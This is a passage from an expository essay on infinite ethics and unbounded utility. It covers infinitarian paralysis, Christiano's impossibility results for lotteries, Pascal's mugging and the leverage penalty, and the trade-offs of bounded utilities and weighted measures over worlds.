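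Evidence doesn't remove the problem. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* considers programs that have everything an observer has seen so far written into them. Suppose that part takes $C$ bits, and that specifying a number $m$ takes another $\log_2 m$ bits. The program's weight is then $2^{-C}/m$. If the program goes on to create $f(m)$ units of value, these worlds contribute

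$$2^{-C}\sum_m\frac{f(m)}{m}.$$

If $f(m)=m$, every term is the same and the total is infinite. The observer's evidence fits all these worlds perfectly, so it rules none of them out.

### Infinite totals and equal treatment

Someone who doesn't weight locations faces a problem even sooner. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many happy lives and infinitely many miserable ones. Nick Bostrom worried that no finite act could then change the total, because adding one good life to an infinite number of them leaves the number infinite, a problem he called "infinitarian paralysis". The earlier argument that affecting only a small share of reality shouldn't change the decision doesn't help, because it relied on subtracting the value of the rest of reality, and infinity minus infinity has no definite answer.

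The walker has this problem even if she thinks space is probably finite. If she gives even a one-in-a-million chance to an infinite amount of good, the expected total is infinite whatever she does.

An obvious repair is to ignore the totals and look only at what changes. An outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one is better overall. Economists call this the *Pareto principle*. Under this principle, Roz should row out, however many children live or die elsewhere.

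But the Pareto principle conflicts with treating all locations alike. Imagine a road that is endless in both directions, with a walker at every whole number. It is raining, and everyone from 0 upwards has an umbrella, while everyone below 0 is getting wet. Walker −1 is then given an umbrella. She is better off and nobody is worse off, so this is an improvement by the Pareto principle. Yet the new arrangement is the old one shifted by one place. If it doesn't matter which places the dry walkers occupy, the two arrangements should be equally good.

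One compromise is to treat locations alike only when finitely many people exchange places. If an act affects only finitely many people, we can add up their gains and losses and ignore everyone else. This respects the Pareto principle, and it doesn't matter which of two people gets a particular benefit. The compromise would be enough for most decisions if each person decided only for herself. But if infinitely many copies of the walker make the same choice, their choices affect infinitely many places, and the compromise may give no answer.

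The difficulty remains even when the value at each place is limited. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* describes each possible future as an endless list of utilities, one for each generation, with a limit on how high or low each can be. It reports theorems showing that no ranking of all these lists meets every condition that seems reasonable.

Another approach treats an infinite world as the limit of finite ones. Suppose one machine creates a happy person every day for ever, and another creates one every second day. If each day counts for 1 per cent less than the day before, the first machine's output is worth 100 and the second's about 50. As the discount shrinks towards zero, both figures grow without limit, but their ratio approaches two to one, which seems right. A commenter defending this method pointed out that physicists use similar ones to get sensible results from infinite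 sums.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a doubt about ordering people by time in the same discussion. We can pair each person from the daily machine with exactly one person from the other, so the two populations still look equally good to someone who thinks it makes no difference when people live. Specifying an order tells us which machine to choose, but it requires us to give up treating all locations alike. Separate mathematical worlds also have no shared time in which to order people.

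### A lottery that is better than itself

Perhaps the walker could stop adding up utilities and just compare gambles directly. A 2022 forum post by Paul Christiano, *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, shows that this doesn't avoid the problem. Christiano doesn't assume that she has a utility function, that she can compare every pair of gambles, or that her preferences are transitive. He shows that no set of preferences can meet these three conditions:

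- *Antisymmetry.* She never prefers A to B while also preferring B to A.
- *Unbounded utilities.* There is a baseline outcome and an endless series of better ones. She would rather toss a fair coin between the baseline and the next outcome in the series than have the current one for certain.
- *Dominance.* If she replaces every prize in a lottery with something she prefers, and keeps the chances the same, she prefers the new lottery. This holds even if there are infinitely many prizes.

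To see why, suppose the baseline is worth 0 and the prizes are worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. A coin toss for 3 is worth 1.5, which is better than a certain 1. Likewise, a coin toss for any later prize is better than the certainty of the prize before it. The lottery begins as follows.

| Original prize | Chance | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | A coin toss between nothing and 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | A coin toss between nothing and 3 |
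| 3 | 1/8 | A coin toss between nothing and 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | A coin toss between nothing and 27 |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance she prefers the new lottery. In the new lottery, the chance of winning nothing is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ..., which is 1/2. The chance of winning 1 is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the chance of winning 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8. All the chances are the same as before, so she prefers the lottery to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

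A reader of the post objected that rearranging an infinite sum is unsafe, as it was with the umbrella. But the proof adds only probabilities, not utilities. Probabilities are never negative and sum to 1, so rearranging them doesn't change the total.

The result is worse if outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad. For example, a lottery could have chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on for outcomes worth +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on. Multiplying each outcome's value by its chance gives +0.5, −0.75, +1.125, −1.6875 and so on. If we pair the terms from the beginning, every pair is negative, so the lottery is a mixture of gambles that are all worse than nothing. If we set the first term aside and pair the rest, the first term and every pair are positive, so the same lottery is a mixture of gambles that are all better than nothing. Christiano now needs only a weaker form of dominance to get the contradiction,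 which says that a mixture of gambles that are all better than some outcome is better than that outcome, and likewise for worse.

These preferences could also cost her money. Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount and holds a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble, which pays $2^n$ dollars with probability $2^{-n}$ for each positive whole number $n$. She then values the ticket more than any finite sum. When she checks it, it will pay some finite amount, such as 16 dollars. Whatever the amount, she would give it up and pay another thousand dollars for a new ticket. She is therefore certain to pay a thousand dollars to replace a ticket with another just like it. Nobody could actually sell her such a ticket, so it would be hard to exploit her this way in practice.

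### Keeping unbounded utility

One way to keep unbounded utility is to say that infinitely good gambles can't be compared. But then, once the walker's prospects are infinitely good, she wouldn't care about getting an extra dollar in every world or doubling the probability of all the good worlds. If she had a 1 per cent chance of playing the St Petersburg gamble and a 99 per cent chance of a billion years of torture, she would have no reason to want the percentages reversed.

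Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. Christiano finds this worse than giving up unbounded utility, because it breaks dominance even for finite lotteries. When an agent mixes several gambles, the probabilities of some results can fall below the threshold, so she could prefer one mixture to another even though she prefers each part of the second to the matching part of the first.

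Several commenters preferred to keep unbounded utility and forbid the troublesome lotteries. This works mathematically, because if world $n$ has value $2^n$ but its weight falls as fast as $4^{-n}$, the sum is finite. Christiano replied that our own uncertainty seems to be one of the forbidden lotteries. He thinks that some possible universes with 3↑↑↑3 inhabitants are only about $2^{1000}$ times less likely than ours, and that it would be very surprising to learn that nobody could reasonably give them even that much probability. Allowing only lotteries with finitely many results is no easier. If a child could face any of infinitely many decisions as an adult, the parents' choice of how to raise the child already has infinitely many possible results.

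One commenter thought that principles developed for finite cases might need changing for infinite ones. The St Petersburg gamble is worth more than any prize it can give, so it is not surprising that ordinary principles give strange results. This is a fair point about dominance, which looks obvious mainly because of finite examples. It is less persuasive against the version with gains and losses, where avoiding the contradiction means accepting that a mixture of good gambles can be bad.

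Christiano prefers to give up unbounded utility. He grants that some people may not be able to, since a person can't stop valuing something without limit just because doing so leads to paradoxes. He suggests that such a person should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty and look for a replacement, though nobody has yet shown what that would be.

### Five dollars for a googolplex lives

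In 2007 Yudkowsky invented a story to show how these sums could affect a single decision. A man stops you and claims that our universe is a simulation and that he has magical powers from outside it. He says he will use them to save an astronomical number of lives if you give him five dollars. Yudkowsky called this *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is a good reason to believe in God.

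If the man promises to save a googol lives ($10^{100}$), you can reply that his story is too complicated to be worth five dollars. A claim that takes more than 332 bits to describe has a prior probability below about $10^{-100}$, so the expected number of lives saved is less than one. If he promises to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), that reply works only if his story takes more than a googol bits to describe. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits, which gives it a probability of about $10^{-301}$. The expected number of lives saved is then about $10^{10^{100}-301}$, so under expected utility you should hand over the money.

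Refusing would have higher expected utility only if he were very nearly as likely to save the lives when you refused as when you paid. If paying made the rescue more likely by even one part in $10^{1000}$, it would still be worth far more than five dollars.

Yudkowsky points out that the problem remains even if the man never appears. There is still some tiny chance that your next action will affect 3↑↑4 people, and a tinier one that it will affect 3↑↑5, and these possibilities would determine every decision. He also regrets that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any charitable appeal with high stakes. The stakes in the visible universe, which has about $10^{80}$ atoms, are too small to cause this problem.

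### A penalty for being important

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that any one person should be very unlikely to have so much influence. If $N$ people exist, only a few of them can be in a position where the fate of all the others depends on them. A person who doesn't know which of the $N$ people she is should therefore assign a probability of at most about $1/N$ to being in that position. Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty*.

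The penalty cancels the size of the promise. Suppose the man's story takes 60 bits to describe, and he supports it with evidence that would be $10^{20}$ times more likely if it were true. The expected number of lives saved is roughly

$$N\times\frac{2^{-60}}{N}\times10^{20}\approx87.$$

You should respond to the strength of his evidence, and it makes no difference how many lives he mentions.

The title of *Pascal's Muggle* refers to someone who applies the penalty and says the man must be lying about the googolplex lives, even after he tears open the sky to reveal himself sitting at a console. She can't believe him because she would need about a googol bits of evidence to overcome the penalty, and her brain receives something like a million bits a second. Soon afterwards, a colleague at her physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. They imply that humanity's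 descendants could number a googolplex, so she has to reject the equations too.

The penalty is not a problem for more ordinary claims. If the future contains $10^{80}$ centuries of life and depends on the hundred billion people who have lived so far, Yudkowsky puts the prior probability of being one of those people at about $10^{-68}$. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence. He is uneasy about someone paying the man while almost certain that the man is lying, but he can't find a better rule than combining the leverage penalty with the simplicity prior.

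Alex Mennen, another forum writer, argues that this isn't why people refuse to pay. Suppose that after opening the sky, the man adds that if he is telling the truth, some other surprising claim is also true. Most people would take that as a reason to bet on the other claim at good enough odds. If they really thought he had a one in 3↑↑↑3 chance of being honest, his remark would not affect their bets.

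Someone also cannot apply the penalty now and plan to drop it if the sky opens. If she thinks there is a $10^{-12}$ chance that she will see the sky open, and that she would then give the man a one-in-a-thousand chance of being honest, her present probability that he is honest must be at least $10^{-15}$.

Mennen also describes a version of the story to which the penalty doesn't apply. There are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you, and the man will approach one of them and kill the rest if that copy refuses to pay. If you choose a policy for all the copies, as updateless decision theory recommends, you don't need to ask how likely you were to be the one he approached. A policy of paying saves almost all the copies, and the hypothesis is far more probable than one in 3↑↑↑3. The penalty is therefore a poor fit for anyone who accepts updateless decision theory, though the argument gives no reason to doubt the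 penalty if you reject that theory.

Christiano similarly argues that if one decision could affect 3↑↑↑3 people, there could also be 3↑↑↑3 people making correlated ordinary decisions, such as whether to eat a sandwich. The stakes of eating a sandwich would then be just as large. The leverage penalty makes it unlikely that any one person is especially important, but it doesn't make the total stakes finite.

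### A fixed amount to share out

UDASSA limits the promise in another way, because it divides each world's weight among all the moments in that world. If the man's story adds 100 bits to the description of an ordinary world, the world in which it is true has about $10^{-30}$ times the ordinary world's weight. That weight would be divided among everyone there, whether the man promises a googolplex lives or 3↑↑↑3, so promising more lives only makes each one count for less.

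The arithmetic resembles the leverage penalty, but when the sky opens, the walker can still accept that the googolplex people exist and that she can save them.

The limit doesn't guarantee that she should keep her five dollars. Suppose she has $10^{-40}$ of her own world's weight. Everyone in the man's world would then together have about ten billion times her weight, and saving them would matter far more than anything she could buy for herself. But she could use the money to help other people in her own world. If spending it there gave her even a $10^{-29}$ chance of benefiting everyone in it as much, that would be better than giving it to the man. Christiano expects something similar wherever utilities are very large but bounded. He thinks the sensible plan is still to keep one's options open, work out what is going on and stay sane.

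A measure that adds up to 1 guarantees a finite total only if the value of each moment is also bounded. If one person's happiness at one time has no maximum, the man can promise a single person ever greater joy. A moment with a weight of $2^{-n}$ could then contain $2^n$ units of happiness, and the sum would be infinite again.

### A ceiling on utility

The remaining answer is to limit utility directly. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1, and five dollars is worth $10^{-15}$ on the same scale. The walker should then pay only if the chance that the man is honest exceeds $10^{-15}$, however many lives he promises. When he opens the sky, that chance might rise to one in a thousand, in which case she should pay.

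Mennen thinks most people already have bounded utilities, whether or not they realise it. On his account, having an unbounded utility function means that for any probability, however small, there is some prize good enough to make you pay for that chance of winning it. Almost everyone refuses to pay a man who promises such a prize, and would keep refusing however much he promised. They may refuse because they dislike being manipulated, but Mennen sees no better test of whether someone's utility is bounded.

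Mennen also argues against linear utility with less extreme numbers. In one example, humanity chooses between a guaranteed future of $10^{100}$ long and happy lives and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $10^{102}$ such lives and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. If value is proportional to the number of lives, the gamble is ten times better, but Mennen expects almost everyone to reject it. One commenter replied that people treat $10^{100}$ and $10^{102}$ as if they were 100 and 102, and said he would tentatively take the gamble. Mennen answered that when a preference is this strong and the arguments against it are this weak, we should stop calling it a bias. In his other example, a person can either live many more ordinary years or relive one good year repeatedly, each time without remembering the previous times. Most people would choose the ordinary years, even if the repeated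 year was better than average.

These examples count against linear utility, but they don't show that utility has a ceiling. If utility is the cube root of the number of lives, it grows without limit, yet the certain future is worth about twice as much as the gamble. But this utility function doesn't stop the man, because the cube root of a googolplex is still vastly greater than $10^{301}$.

The theorems that justify using utility functions are a further reason to put a ceiling on utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, but their theorem covers only gambles with finitely many possible results. Savage's theorem also covers gambles with infinitely many results, but its axioms imply that utility is bounded. Neither theorem therefore supports maximising expected utility with an unbounded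 utility function when there are infinitely many possible worlds.

A ceiling has costs of its own. Suppose the utility of $N$ happy lives is

$$U(N)=\frac{N}{N+10^{10}}.$$

A world of ten billion people has a utility of 0.5, and if a billion of them die, it falls by about 0.026. A world of $10^{15}$ people has a utility of 0.99999, and a billion deaths lower it by about $10^{-11}$. The deaths matter more than two billion times as much in the smaller world, though each victim loses just as much. If the walker didn't know which world she was in, she would make almost all her decisions as if she were in the smaller one. If she knew she was in the larger one, she would refuse any risk of extinction above one in 100,000, even if success would make the population infinite.

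It is also unclear where to put the ceiling. If it is too high, the man can still take her money with a smaller promise and a more believable story. If it is low enough to protect her from him, her utility may already be close to it, which would leave her little reason to improve the world further. And if her utility depends on the total number of happy lives, a ceiling doesn't prevent paralysis, because in an infinite universe that number is already infinite and her utility is at its maximum whatever she does.

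A less severe version puts the ceiling on each world's value separately. Christiano doesn't think that a universe with $10^{30}$ people matters ten billion times as much as an equally simple one with $10^{20}$. He might care about it twice as much, or hardly any more. He thinks that twice as much flourishing within any one universe is nearly twice as good. If the weights of the worlds add up to 1 and no world's value can exceed some fixed amount, the total is finite. He accepts the consequence that each life counts for less in a larger universe.

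### What a bounded measure costs

A measure with a total of 1, combined with a limit on the value of each moment, deals with all of these problems. If every moment has a value between −1 and 1, the weighted total is also between −1 and 1, and it doesn't depend on the order in which we add the terms. This also removes the paralysis, because as long as walker −1 has some positive weight, giving her an umbrella raises the total, as the Pareto principle requires.

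The drawback is that we can no longer treat all locations alike, because infinitely many places can't have equal positive shares. In the endless row of numbered walkers whose weights came from the length of their addresses, walker 1 has half of the total weight, while walkers 512 to 1,023 share 1/1,024 of it. Keeping walker 1 dry therefore counts 512 times as much as keeping all 512 of those walkers dry. People who are far from wherever the addresses start, or whose worlds take many bits to describe, count for less through no fault of their own.

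Whether an act is good or bad can also depend on the choice of weights. Suppose a correlated decision makes every odd-numbered walker better off by 1 and every even-numbered walker worse off by 1. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the odd-numbered walkers have two thirds of the total weight, so the act is good. If we swap the labels of walkers 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, the people who benefit have only one third of the total weight, so the act is bad. The weighted answer therefore depends on how the walkers are labeled, which is no less arbitrary than the order of adding that determined the unweighted answer.

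This matters much less when an act affects only people close together. Finding one person in a town instead of another probably takes few extra bits, so their weights are unlikely to differ enough to change whether the walker should share her umbrella. It matters most for trades between distant places or separate worlds, and for choices that infinitely many copies make together.

Carlsmith (2022) argues in *A Stranger Priority* that infinities undermine a "simple, bullet-biting utilitarianism". This view appeals partly because its followers can accept any number of strange conclusions and still know that they are increasing total happiness. Carlsmith thinks that infinities make some of our theories break down, which is worse than leading to strange conclusions. A bounded measure gives these utilitarians a total to maximise again, but they have to choose the weights first, and the principle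 that everyone's happiness counts equally doesn't determine what they should be.

A cap on the weights works equally well whether they are degrees of reality or degrees of caring. In a discussion of Matolcsi's framework, a commenter pointed out that it keeps one enormous possibility from dominating because it caps each distribution, not because it treats the weights as care. Matolcsi agreed that the cap was crucial. Someone who cares equally about infinitely many people has caring weights with an infinite total, so the caring view alone doesn't help her. An objective measure wouldn't help either if the amount of reality were infinite. The interpretation of the weights does affect how a person could defend her choice of them to walker 1,000. She can say that there is less of him if the weights are facts, but she has to say that she cares about him less if they are degrees of caring.
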